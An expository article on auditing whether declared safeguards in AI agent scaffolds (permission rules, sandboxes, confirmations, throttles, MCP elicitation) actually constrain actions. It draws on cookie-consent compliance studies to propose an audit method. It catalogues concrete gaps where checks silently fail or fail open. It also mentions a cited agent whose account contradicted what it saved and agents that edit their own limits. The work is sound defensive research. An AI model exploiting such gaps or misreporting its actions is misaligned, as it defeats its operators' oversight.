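# Verifying That Declared Safeguards in AI Agent Scaffolds Constrain Behavior

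## Agent scaffolds and what it means for a safeguard to bind

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that edit files, run commands, query databases or send messages. The model only produces text. A separate program, the scaffold (some sources say "harness"), sends the model its instructions, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it and passes the results back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds for programming. Developers also build their own agents with software development kits (SDKs), which supply a scaffold as a library.

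An agent can delete the wrong file or spend too much money, so scaffolds usually include safeguards, which are of three main types. A throttle caps how much an agent may do, counted in steps, retries, calls per minute, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or money. A confirmation holds an action until a person allows or denies it. A permission check allows, denies or escalates an action according to the tool, file, command or address involved. A safeguard counts as declared if code, configuration, documentation or a tool's metadata presents it as in force. Declaring a safeguard is not enough to make it work. If a rule is in a file that no program reads, for example, the agent will run without it and no error will reveal the problem.

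### One request through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the cycle that drives an agent. The scaffold assembles the user's message and other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. The scaffold runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call, but a single user message can set off hundreds of calls first.

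A user might ask an agent to "delete the old draft". *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connected several agents to a small note-keeping program and gave them almost exactly this task. The scaffold puts the request into a prompt along with descriptions of the available tools, including one that lists notes and one that deletes them. A throttle can act before the model runs: if the agent has used up its steps or its budget, the scaffold ends the run. Otherwise the model might first ask for the list of notes, to find the exact title. On the next pass, its reply contains a call to the delete tool with "old draft" as the argument. The scaffold parses the reply, picking out the tool's name and arguments and checking their form. At this stage the deletion is only an attempt, and the note still exists.

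The permission check and the confirmation belong between parsing the call and running it. The permission check compares the call with a list of rules. If the matching rule requires a person's consent, the confirmation pauses the loop and shows the user the pending deletion. A limit on calls per minute could also go here. If the call is allowed, the scaffold runs the delete tool and the note is deleted, so the attempt is now an execution. A safeguard's enforcement point is the place where it inspects an action and can stop it.

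If the scaffold refuses the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK, which packages Claude Code's loop for other developers, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a refusal blocks only that attempt, and the next one may reach the same note another way.

A safeguard binds if the action it forbids does not take effect when the agent attempts it. If a safeguard forbids deleting a note, for example, the note's survival is evidence only if the model tried to delete it. Survival should be checked in the list of notes, since the model's closing message may be wrong. A course exercise in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* tests a safeguard this way. Students ask Codex to write a file outside the folders open to it, deny the prompt, and confirm that no file appeared.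 A confirmation safeguard forbids acting without the user's approval, so it still binds mechanically when a user approves a prompt without reading it. How well people judge prompts is a separate question, as is the approval fatigue that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes.

### Instructions and enforced rules

The easiest way to protect the draft is to write "never delete a note without asking me" in the prompt. The model will often comply, but nothing in the scaffold has changed, so if the model calls the delete tool anyway, the tool runs. Claude Code reads standing instructions of this kind from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's permission documentation states that these instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Wang and colleagues, who examined 21 agent products, likewise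 conclude that such files depend on the model's compliance.

Instructions can also drop out of the conversation. A model can process only so much text at once, and when a session nears that limit, the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the session, and recommends putting persistent rules in CLAUDE.md because the scaffold resends its text with every request.

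Prompt text can still reduce accidents by making the model attempt fewer forbidden actions, whereas an enforced rule controls which actions are executed. The two are easy to confuse because scaffolds often describe the enforced rules in the prompt. Bolin explains that Codex inserts a message listing the folders the model may write to and when it should ask for permission. Separate code enforces the boundary. A scaffold with no such code could include the same message, so someone reading only the prompt could not tell whether the boundary was enforced.

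Claude Code enforces three kinds of rules. An allow rule lets a call run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, regardless of how specific each rule is. Suppose a user allows every tool of the note-keeping program and adds an ask rule for the delete tool. Deletions then prompt, and everything else runs without a prompt. If the user instead sets an ask rule for the whole program and an allow rule for listing notes, even listing prompts, because the ask rule matches first. When no rule matches, the session's permission mode decides, and one of the modes skips permission prompts.

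A deny rule that names a whole tool hides that tool from the model, so the model never attempts the call. One that names a pattern, such as commands beginning with a certain word, leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

All of these rules operate inside the application, on a tool call that has not yet run. Once a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) has started, they cannot control what the resulting process does. A sandbox limits that process with a boundary on files and network access that the operating system enforces. UT Austin's slides treat what the agent can touch and when it must ask as separate questions.

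A sandbox has its own limits of coverage. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for the university's computer users, names as the most common mistake the belief that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. Anthropic's sandbox documentation confines it to shell commands and the processes they start. Codex draws a similar line, with a sandbox around its own shell tool only. What protects the old draft in Claude Code therefore depends on the route to it:

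| Route to the draft | Permission rules | Sandbox, when on |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file-editing tool | Cover the file's path | Does not apply |
| Shell command that names the file | Cover the command's text, and the file's path for commands that Claude Code recognizes | Applies |
| Script that opens the file itself | Cover only the command that starts the script | Applies |
| Tool from an outside program | Cover the tool, mainly by name | Does not apply |

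Even where the sandbox applies, commands can write to the session's working folder by default, so protecting a draft in that folder would require a further restriction.

### Tools from outside: the Model Context Protocol

Outside programs usually connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The host is the application that runs the model, such as Claude Code, and the server is the program that offers the tools, such as the note-keeper. The protocol's architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call ("SHOULD") and requires servers to limit the rate of calls ("MUST").

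A server can annotate a tool with four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Each hint defaults to the worst case, so a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. Hosts mostly use the hints to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt. A post on the protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), stresses that annotations "aren't enforcement", since a server can label a deleting tool as read-only. Even an accurate annotation only describes the tool and does not guarantee that anyone will be asked to confirm a call.

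Elicitation lets the server itself ask the user a question. In the current design, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the server answers a tool call with a request for input instead of a result. The host shows the question and repeats the call with the user's response. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the user can accept, decline or cancel, and the host must declare in advance that it supports elicitation.

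Confirmation for deleting the draft can thus be enforced in the host, before it forwards the call, or in the server, before it acts. The server cannot detect whether the host has already prompted the user. If the host does not support elicitation, the server has to proceed or refuse without the user's input, and Yao and colleagues point out that the specification leaves open which it should do. Proceeding when a check cannot run is called failing open, and refusing is called failing closed.

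### Seven links between a declaration and its effect

A safeguard binds only if seven conditions all hold. Most of the failures described below come from Claude Code's documentation, because it describes the tool's gaps in detail. The number of Claude Code examples is not evidence that other scaffolds have fewer gaps.

1. Someone has declared it. A server author may publish a delete tool with no confirmation and no annotation, while the user simply assumes that the agent will ask first. Here the only thing that fails is the assumption.

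2. Someone has implemented it. A project may contain a file named .claudeignore, listing files that the agent should leave alone, in the manner of the ignore files that other programming tools read. In Claude Code it has no effect, and Anthropic tells users to move the entries into deny rules. A near relative is the deny rule that names the search tool and a folder. Claude Code accepts the rule and never compares a search with it, whereas a rule on reading the same folder works.

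3. It is on. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. Enabling it may not be enough either: if the machine lacks a required component, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, which is a fail-open design. A separate setting makes it exit at startup instead.

4. It sits on the path that the action takes. A user can turn the sandbox on and list a folder that commands may not read. The built-in Read tool works outside the sandbox, so that entry does not stop it from opening files in the folder.

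5. The scaffold consults it. Users can attach their own checks to Claude Code, known as hooks, which run before a tool call. Each hook has a matcher that selects the tools it covers. Anthropic's hook reference gives the case of a matcher that consists of a server's name alone, where the user means every tool on that server. Claude Code compares it with full tool names, finds none that is identical, and never runs the hook.

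6. It decides correctly. A user adds a deny rule for "/secrets/**" to their personal settings, with the project's secrets folder in mind. Claude Code interprets the leading slash relative to where the settings live, so the rule guards a secrets folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory. The check runs on every read and finds no match for the files that the user meant.

7. The decision takes effect in time. The Agent SDK's spending cap depends on the cost of each response, which the scaffold learns only when the response arrives. With a cap of $5.00 and $4.90 already spent, a response that costs $0.40 still completes and brings the total to $5.30. Helper agents that are running at that moment can add more before they stop. The cap does end the run, so it is far from worthless, but $5.00 is not the most that the run can cost.

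Whether some of these cases count as failures is debatable. Anthropic's manual explains the leading slash, so a strict reader could say that the secrets rule worked correctly, and Anthropic makes no promise about .claudeignore. In both cases, the user declared the safeguard in a configuration file that appears to work. Anyone counting failures has to decide first whether the plain reading of the configuration or the manual defines the safeguard, because the same line can be a failure by one and correct behaviour by the other. The spending cap also depends on how strictly failure is defined, because it does not bind on the response that crosses the limit but does bind on what follows.

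### Four states that counts often mix

Suppose an agent deletes an old draft without asking anyone. There may have been no safeguard, or an optional one, such as an approval setting in an SDK, that the developer left off. Or the scaffold may have declared a confirmation step that did not bind. If the safeguard binds, the draft stays until someone approves the deletion.

Yao and colleagues describe a real server whose tool for deleting an entire database requests confirmation from the user through elicitation, but proceeds without it if the host does not support elicitation. Several popular hosts, including the coding agent Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK, by default neither relay such requests nor show a prompt of their own. The confirmation step in the server's code looks like a safeguard but never runs on these hosts under their default settings, while the same code binds on a host that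 relays the request. Whether the safeguard binds therefore depends on the combination of server, host and settings, so a verdict on the server alone would be incomplete.

For their own counts, they treat a confirmation that an operator has to enable as absent. This suits their purpose of learning whether a person has to approve actions on the default path, the code that runs when nobody changes the settings. As a result, the 32 of 41 hosts that they found without a default approval step include both SDKs with an approval option that is off and SDKs with no such option. Someone can turn on the option in the first group but has to write the safeguard in the second. In both cases, a developer who reads the documentation carefully can find out which situation applies. When a declared safeguard does not bind, however, careful reading makes matters worse because it supports the false belief that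 the safeguard constrains behavior.

A declared safeguard fails silently if it does not bind and neither the user nor the operator gets an error or a warning. Claude Code has a borderline case. When it loads a settings file, it skips any rule for an MCP tool that contains parentheses, so a deny rule written that way blocks nothing. It lists the skipped rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts, so the user can correct it. In an unattended run, nobody is there to read a dialog, so the same rule comes much closer to failing silently.

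## How consent studies compare a stated choice with what a website does

Silent failures also occur on websites, where researchers have measured them for years. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website, or another company whose code runs on the page, stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a login or shopping basket working, while others let advertising companies recognize the same person on many sites. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive requires sites to get consent before setting cookies that their service does not strictly need, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines valid consent. Sites usually ask for consent through a cookie banner with buttons such as "Accept all" and "Reject all".

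When a visitor clicks "Reject all" on a cookie banner, the page looks the same whether the click blocked the advertising cookies or only closed the banner. In a consent study, researchers make the choice, usually with an automated browser called a crawler, and then inspect what the browser has stored and sent. The same comparison can work for agent scaffolds, where a user also chooses a setting and may get no sign of whether it took effect.

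### Comparing the click with the stored choice

In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) made the first systematic comparison between the choices visitors make in banners and the choices sites store. An industry framework, published in 2018 by the advertising association IAB Europe, made this possible. It applies to consent management providers, the outside companies that supply many sites' banners. The provider encodes the visitor's answer in a consent string, a short text that it stores in the browser. The string lists which of five data-processing purposes the visitor has agreed to and which advertisers may rely on that consent. Every provider must also supply a function that advertisers on the page can call to get the string. The researchers' crawler called this function, as an advertiser would, and decoded the reply.

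They started from 28,257 popular sites, with up to 1,000 each from 31 European country domains and from .com, .org and .eu. The crawler skipped 3,633 sites whose published rules exclude automated visitors, and another 1,675 did not load. It found the standard function on 1,426 (6.2%) of the remaining 22,949.

To test for consent stored too early, the crawler opened each of the 1,426 sites, waited for the page to load and read the consent string without clicking anything. If the string already recorded consent to at least one purpose, the site had stored consent before any choice was made. This happened on 141 sites, and on 111 of them the string recorded consent to all five purposes.

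The other tests required a person, because the standard does not specify what a banner looks like and the crawler could not find the buttons by itself. The researchers chose 560 of the 1,426 sites, taking .com sites and sites from countries whose languages they spoke. An operator opened each one in a clean browser and clicked through every button and link, looking for a way to refuse. On 14 sites the banner was missing or broken, and 38 offered no way to refuse. On the other 508, the operator noted whether any options were pre-selected, then refused everything and let the crawler read the string.

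| Suspected violation | How the researchers tested for it | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Consent stored before a choice | Crawler reads the string without clicking | 141 of 1,426 (9.9%) |
| No way to refuse | Operator searches the banner | 38 of 560 (6.8%) |
| Pre-selected options | Operator inspects the settings | 236 of 508 (46.5%) |
| Refusal not respected | Operator refuses, crawler reads the string | 27 of 508 (5.3%) |
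| At least one of the above | | 304 of 560 (54%) |

The paper's introduction gives the 27 ignored refusals as a share of all 560 sites, but 508 is the better base because only those sites offered a way to refuse. The 54% also needs care, because 236 of those 304 sites pre-selected options, which anyone who opens the settings can see. Visitors can't see in the same way that a site has recorded consent before they chose or ignored their refusal. One popular site with tutorials for web developers pre-selected the options and still recorded consent after the operator had deselected them.

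The rate of ignored refusals depends heavily on how many purposes must still be granted for a refusal to count as ignored. Matte and colleagues required all five, since a provider might argue that some purposes do not need consent. On another 34 sites, the consent string still granted one to four purposes. Including those sites would raise the rate from 5.3% to 12%.

The results also varied between sites that used the same provider. Of the 48 sites with a banner from OneTrust, one of the largest providers, 4 ignored the refusal and the rest passed. Providers offer several versions of their banners, and site owners can customize them, so the researchers treat responsibility as shared between the two. They call their findings "suspected" violations because only a court could settle the legal question.

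A wrong string on one site could also affect others. Some providers kept the string in a shared cookie that every participating provider could read. On 20 sites, a refusal led to a positive string in this cookie. To find out whether other sites would use such a string, the researchers planted one in a clean browser and queried each site for the visitor's choice. At least 62 of the 1,426 sites returned the planted string, although nobody had interacted with their banners.

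### From the stored choice to cookies and trackers

A correct consent string shows at most that the site recorded the refusal. Even that is uncertain, because the string carries no proof of who wrote it. Matte and colleagues found requests on 37 sites with strings that named a different provider from the one running the banner, and suspect that other scripts on the page had forged the strings. A better test needs ground truth, meaning a record of what happened that does not come from the component being tested. For a banner, this can be the browser's own log of cookies and network requests.

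As a first step, the researchers counted requests to known tracking companies on the 508 sites that allowed a refusal. The average was 22.5 per site before any choice, 28.8 after a refusal and 39.6 after acceptance. The 27 sites that ignored refusals were too few to explain the rise from 22.5 to 28.8. The researchers guess that some scripts wait for the visitor to answer the banner and then run regardless of the answer.

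Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) based *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* entirely on cookies instead of consent strings, so they could include banners outside the industry standard. Their crawler worked through a list of 97,090 sites popular in the EU and the UK. It found banners by their position on the page and sentences that mention cookies. A machine-learning model sorted the buttons into types such as accept, reject, close, save and settings. The crawler made up to five independent visits to each site, on which it either accepted, refused, closed the banner, saved the default settings, or did nothing. After each click it opened random subpages and scrolled to the bottom, because many cookies appear only once a visitor starts browsing. Another model predicted whether each cookie served analytics or advertising. If such cookies appeared after the crawler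 refused them, the site had probably ignored the refusal.

Of the banners in the study, 56.7% had no option to refuse. Among sites that offered one, 65.4% probably collected data after a user refused. More popular sites were more likely to offer a reject button, but also more likely to track the people who used it. Judging sites only by their banners would therefore have overrated the popular ones.

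The 5.3% in the earlier study and the 65.4% in the later one measure different things, so they are not evidence of a twelvefold deterioration. The 5.3% covers sites whose stored record contradicts the user's click, while the 65.4% covers sites that set cookies which contradict the click. A site can store a refusal correctly and still set an advertising cookie. The samples also differ, and the larger figure depends on a model's prediction of what each cookie is for.

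Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, compared the cookies that sites use with the sites' own declarations. Many consent banners have a settings menu that lists individual cookies by category. Their tool, ConsentChk, sets a choice in this menu and then checks each cookie in the browser. If the site uses a cookie that the visitor rejected, that is an ignored rejection. If the menu doesn't list a cookie, it is undeclared, and the visitor had no chance to refuse it. They visited 1,793 sites from eight regions, and in every region at least 96% of the sites had one or more violations, partly because a single undeclared cookie is enough to count. The distinction is useful for repairs, because an ignored rejection means the blocking needs fixing, while an undeclared cookie means the list is incomplete.

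Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) report the newest cookie counts in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*. In May 2026 they tried to crawl 3,000 sites from the UK, reached 2,061 and found a banner on 1,058. Their crawler cleared the browser before testing each choice on a site, and waited 60 seconds on each visit for late requests.

| | Before any choice | After refusal | After acceptance |
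|---|---|---|---|
| Sites measured | 1,058 | 602 | 899 |
| Average cookies per site | 12.7 | 12.8 | 50.6 |
| Average tracker requests per site | 43.4 | 44.5 | 218.5 |
| Median tracker requests per site | 16 | 18 | 51 |

On these averages, sites track about as much after a refusal as before any choice, and far more after an acceptance. But the columns cover different groups of sites, so comparisons within the same site are more reliable. Of the 602 sites where the crawler completed a refusal, 375 made more tracker requests after it than before any choice, 118 made the same number and 109 made fewer. Refusing still led to fewer requests than accepting on 451 of the 590 sites with both measurements.

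A single crawl cannot show how much of the rise on those 375 sites came from the click, because two visits to the same page can differ by chance, for example when different advertisements load. A second visit without a click would have given a baseline. The 12.8 cookies found after a refusal are also not necessarily all violations, since a site may keep the cookies its service needs. Clarke and Mehrnezhad classified 13% of the cookies after refusal as marketing, compared with 34% after acceptance, and could not classify about half.

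### Withdrawn consent

The GDPR also lets visitors withdraw consent. In *Johnny Can’t Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues tested what happens when someone accepts cookies and later withdraws consent. A person had to find the withdrawal option, which could be behind an icon, in the page footer or deep in a privacy policy. The software recorded cookies, stored strings and network traffic at each stage.

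Among the most popular sites, 120 let visitors withdraw consent in the same interface where they had given it. Advertising or analytics cookies remained after withdrawal on 69 of them (57.5%). On most of the sites, the number of these cookies was the same after withdrawal as after acceptance.

The researchers then examined a larger group of 281 sites that used either the industry standard or OneTrust's own format. After a withdrawal, positive consent was still in place on 22 of 136 sites with the standard and on 22 of 152 with OneTrust. After a refusal on a first visit, the figures were 3 of 150 and 10 of 164. Most of this software could therefore record a new visitor's "no", but it was worse at replacing a stored "yes", a failure that studies miss if they test only the first choice.

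Sites may also store the choice in several places, and the copies do not always match. On five sites, the string in the cookie differed from the one the standard function returned. On two of those, the function correctly reported the withdrawal, but the cookie still recorded consent. Those two sites would have passed a test that called the function but failed one that read the cookie.

Companies that had received the original consent often did not receive its withdrawal. On 101 of the 136 sites with the standard, at least one outside company received the consent in a network request but never received the withdrawal that way. On 45 sites, none of the outside companies that had received the consent received the withdrawal that way. On 68 sites, companies that had not received the withdrawal went on to set cookies.

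### Six years of reject buttons

Most of these studies record a single period, but for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 European sites from 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. They counted a banner as compliant if it offered a way to refuse. The compliant share rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

Those percentages refer to the 2,479 of the 11,364 sites on which the crawler detected a banner throughout the period. The number of these with a reject option rose from 73 to 760. This is progress in what sites offer, but tracking may not have fallen to match, because Bouhoula and colleagues found that most sites with a reject option probably kept collecting data after a refusal.

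Regulators seem to have contributed to the rise. In December 2021 the French data protection authority fined Google and Meta because refusing was harder than accepting, and the number of French sites with a reject option rose sharply in the following months. Across countries, compliance correlated with whether the national authority had published guidance (r = 0.62). Dimova and colleagues note that other influences, such as concern for reputation, may also contribute.

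Reject options were also more common with some banner software than with others. In 2024, 55% of banners from the provider Cookiebot had one, compared with 13% of those built with the open-source tool Cookies Consent and 27% of those without a known provider. The share with a reject option rose over the years both for banners from known providers and for the rest. The researchers conclude that site owners drove the change more than providers did.

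### How researchers check their own measurements

A reported violation may be a mistake by the operator or the crawler. Matte and colleagues worried that an operator might overlook a well-hidden refusal option and wrongly record a violation. For each provider with at least one ignored refusal, they chose one site with that violation, then added an equal number of sites without it. A second operator refused consent on all of them without knowing which were which, and a third did the same on new sites. When the operators disagreed, the researchers kept the result with the fewest violations and retested every site that used the same provider. They repeated this procedure for banners that seemed to offer no way to refuse.

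Automated studies have to measure how often their detectors are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. For banners without a reject button, Dimova and colleagues report a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 65.2%. If 1,000 banners lacked the button, the detector would find 652 of them and raise about 61 false alarms, for a total of about 713 flagged banners. Despite the detector's high precision, that total would understate the true number by more than a quarter.

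A steady error of this kind distorts the level more than the trend, but errors can also change over time. To test their replay method, Dimova and colleagues looked for network requests to known consent providers on pages where the crawler had found no banner. By this measure, the share of banners the crawler missed grew from 41% in 2018 to 50% in 2024. The missed banners came from many providers, which makes a serious distortion of the trend less likely but does not rule it out. In a manual check of 500 sites, the method captured 53.2% of the banners that people found.

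Bouhoula and colleagues tested their models separately. The button classifier was right 95.1% of the time, and the model that identifies analytics and advertising cookies had a precision of 98.6%. Since errors from several models can add up, they also inspected 500 sites by hand to evaluate the complete process. As a safeguard, their crawler discarded a button's "reject" label if clicking the button did not make the banner disappear. This catches many wrong clicks, although a banner can also disappear when the visitor closes it without rejecting cookies.

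Sites can drop out of a sample for reasons connected to the result. Clarke and Mehrnezhad could not load 939 of their 3,000 sites. When they rechecked the failures four months later, they found that at least 157 might have loaded if the crawler had tried an unencrypted connection or added "www" to the address. They identified a reject button on 718 sites and completed the refusal on 602. Automated refusal worked on 79% of sites in the most popular group but only 36% in the least popular. The least popular group also had the most cookies after a refusal, an average of 34.3 per site. The 602 sites therefore underrepresent those where refusing seems to work worst, so the overall average of 12.8 cookies is probably too low for the web as a whole.

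Results also depend on where the visitor appears to be, because consent providers let sites apply different rules to different countries. Tang and colleagues found that the same sites set almost 12 more cookies on average for a visitor in the United States than for one in the EU. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (*Global Web, Local Privacy?*, 2026) visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and recorded 50.5% fewer connections to trackers from the EU countries than from the others.

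The archives used for the six-year history had saved European sites from American addresses, which could have skewed the results because a site may show different banners to visitors in different places. To check, Dimova and colleagues crawled 500 sites from both places. They detected 73.7% of banners from an EU address and 65.0% from a US one. They consider this gap small enough for their purposes and attribute its small size to their choice of sites with European country domains, which tend to serve the same banner to everyone. A violation rate for global .com sites is hard to interpret unless the location of the test is reported.

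### What a browser cannot observe

The browser's log records what the browser stored, sent and received, but not what a company does with data that reach its servers. Yu and colleagues explain that a site can comply by sending no tracking requests or by holding them back until the visitor consents. It can also send them at once with a note that the visitor has refused, and rely on the recipient to discard the data. In that case, the log shows a request to an advertising company even if the company deletes the data.

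Yu and colleagues therefore measure whether the browser connects to a tracker at all, reasoning that no data is transferred without a connection. This is true of data sent directly from the browser to the tracker, but the site's own server also receives data about the visit and could pass it on. Matte and colleagues point out that advertising exchanges and advertisers send each other consent strings during automated auctions for advertising space, and this traffic runs between servers, where it can't be observed from the browser.

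The blind spot can thus make a site look compliant while its server forwards data, or noncompliant when the recipient discards the data. Kancherla and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent failures to pass on a withdrawal may be false alarms, since a company could learn of the withdrawal through a message between servers. They also could not track companies that had registered with the site's consent software for automatic updates. Checking either possibility would require records from the companies that receive the data, which a crawler cannot collect.

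## An audit design for agent scaffolds

An auditor of agent scaffolds can avoid much of this blind spot by running both the scaffold and the service that receives its actions. If the agent deletes a note, the auditor can check the note store. The design proposed below uses this access to compare declared safeguards with executed actions, much as consent studies compare clicks with cookies. Agent researchers already use most of its parts, though usually in separate studies. Some read the code of hundreds or thousands of projects, while others try to trigger the safeguards of a few scaffolds and record the results. An audit that did both could estimate how often declared safeguards fail to constrain behavior across a defined population of scaffolds.

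### What corresponds to what

| Consent study | Scaffold audit |
|---|---|
| Website | Scaffold at a pinned version, with its settings recorded |
| Cookie banner | Declared safeguard |
| Click on "reject" | A denial, or a limit that the agent reaches |
| Stored consent string | Stored permission state, such as a rule file or a session's list of approvals |
| Cookies set and trackers contacted | Actions executed |
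| Browser's log | A record kept outside the scaffold |

An auditor can hold software at one version, which isn't possible with a live website. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a framework for measuring which agent actions a security control inspects, identifies each software component by a digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so that other researchers can rerun the same test. Auditors also need to preserve the declarations, because documentation can change while the code stays the same. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ten security mechanisms in 40 scaffolds for programming and archived the documentation with capture dates and fingerprints.

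An audit should check the stored permission state separately from whether the tool runs, because a scaffold might save a denial as an approval, or save the denial correctly and run the tool anyway, and each fault needs a different repair. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied agents that can change their own configuration, including the list of folders they may write to. They counted an attempt when the configuration tool received a forbidden change, and an execution when the saved file contained the change. They ignored the model's account of events, which in one case was the opposite of what the file showed.

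### Six types of violation

Five of the violation types below come from consent studies. The sixth, a throttle that the agent exceeds, is new.

| In consent studies | In a scaffold | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent stored before a choice | Action before approval | Leave the prompt unanswered and look for the effect |
| No way to refuse | No means to deny | Attempt the action and look for any step where a person could stop it |
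| Pre-selected options | Approval on by default | Install without changing settings and check whether the scaffold approves on the user's behalf |
| Refusal not respected | Denied but executed | Deny the action and look for the effect |
| Withdrawn consent still in use | Permission withdrawn but still in use | Grant the permission, use it, withdraw it and try again |
| (none) | Throttle exceeded without a stop | Set a low limit and give the agent a task that needs more |

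"No means to deny" and "approval on by default" describe what a scaffold offers, so an audit needs to count them separately from declared safeguards that do not constrain behavior. A combined figure would be as hard to interpret as the 54% that Matte and colleagues report.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested how six agent frameworks pause, cancel and time out, and made a similar distinction. One of them, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. It has no approval step before the action, so Khan left it out of the count of approval steps that leak. Khan also treated "denied but executed" as a consequence when the action had already run during the pause, which avoids counting one defect twice.

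Withdrawn permissions are harder to test. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state between tasks, found only a few recent works that deal directly with permissions. These include mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them or for auditing whether an action had current authority. An auditor will therefore need separate codes for scaffolds that have no way to withdraw a permission and those where the withdrawal fails.

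If grants can be revoked, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) provides a ready-made test case. The agent makes a request under a revoked grant, and the system should deny the request before it goes out, change nothing in the outside world, and record the denial. In another case, the component that held the grant is replaced, and the system should keep denying requests until the replacement gets its own grant.

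Neither case covers work that was under way when the user withdrew permission. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that queues a message before the user cancels it. Even after the controlling program receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the access token and detects that the process has exited, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the action. Zhu and Wang therefore use three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause effects, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. They never count a timeout as success. An audit could adopt the same verdicts and continue monitoring for a stated period after each withdrawal.

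*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of a grant authorized each action. An auditor could then tell whether an action started before or after its permission was withdrawn.

Throttles have no counterpart in consent studies because a throttle depends on a running total, whereas a consent banner records a choice. An auditor might set a limit of five tool calls, script a task that needs 20, and count the calls with a stand-in tool server. The size of the overshoot matters as well as whether the throttle failed, because stopping after six calls is a much smaller failure than making all 20.

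Totals can also exceed a limit when several components share it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a permission intended for a single purchase. If the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item, together they can buy two. A retry after a timeout can also cause a second purchase if the first went through. Throttle tests should therefore include delegation and retries.

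*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches agent code for loops without an effective limit. It classifies inadequate limits as missing, weak, disabled, ineffective or bypassed. A missing limit is not a silent failure if nobody declared one. A turn limit on a helper agent is a better candidate for a silent failure, because it may work exactly as written while an outer loop keeps calling the helper.

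### The procedure

The auditor first writes down which scaffolds the audit covers. Hou and colleagues included 6,549 Python repositories that had at least one GitHub star and were applications rather than frameworks, tutorials or isolated examples. Zhu and colleagues wanted widely used products, so they required at least 1,000 stars for open-source tools and excluded projects that had not been maintained for more than a year. A failure rate from Hou and colleagues' broader population would cover many small projects that hardly anyone uses.

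An audit cannot use a collection of incidents as its population, because the collection does not count the projects where nothing went wrong. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gathered 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and warns that they give no estimate of prevalence.

The auditor then draws a stratified sample by dividing the population into groups, such as popular projects and the rest, and sampling at random within each. A simple random sample might include few or none of the scaffolds that most people use.

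Coders use a written guide to extract the declared safeguards from each sampled scaffold. The guide by Yao and colleagues is a useful model. It defines five levels of confirmation, gives code examples and settles awkward cases in advance, such as telling coders to judge the default path when a tool behaves differently on different paths. In the proposed audit, coders would quote each declaration, give its location and name the action it forbids. They also need to be able to leave a case unresolved. Zhu and colleagues assessed 400 combinations of scaffold and mechanism. They confirmed the mechanism in 205, confirmed its absence in 83 and could not decide on 112. The share with the mechanism is 71% if the unresolved cases are excluded but 51% if they are counted as absent, so auditors should publish the number they could not resolve.

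Two coders label every case independently. Raw agreement can mislead because coders sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Token Budgets*, two raters sorted 113 cases into four classes, such as confirmed incidents and feature requests. They agreed on 89.4%, and the reported kappa of 0.837 implies they would have agreed on about 35% by chance. When two raters sorted 110 cases by the mechanism behind the overrun, kappa was only 0.44. Khan sensibly treats the mechanism categories as exploratory. Auditors could test their coding guide on a small sample and rewrite any definition that coders apply differently.

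The auditor then tries to trigger each safeguard on the audit team's own installations, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous actions. Yao and colleagues deleted notes from a temporary list, and Khan added a line to a log instead of sending an email or taking a payment, as a real agent might. Khan also defined each violation before running the test, which prevents a researcher from adjusting the definition to fit the result.

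A trial is informative only if the safeguard was on and the forbidden action could have succeeded without it. Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the rules must deny, and continue only if the control refuses it and logs the denial. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up could look like one that does not work. Hossain and Mahmud first make every forbidden change to a scratch copy with protection off, because a change that can never be saved would make any safeguard look effective. They also include legitimate requests, so a system that refuses everything does not get a perfect result.

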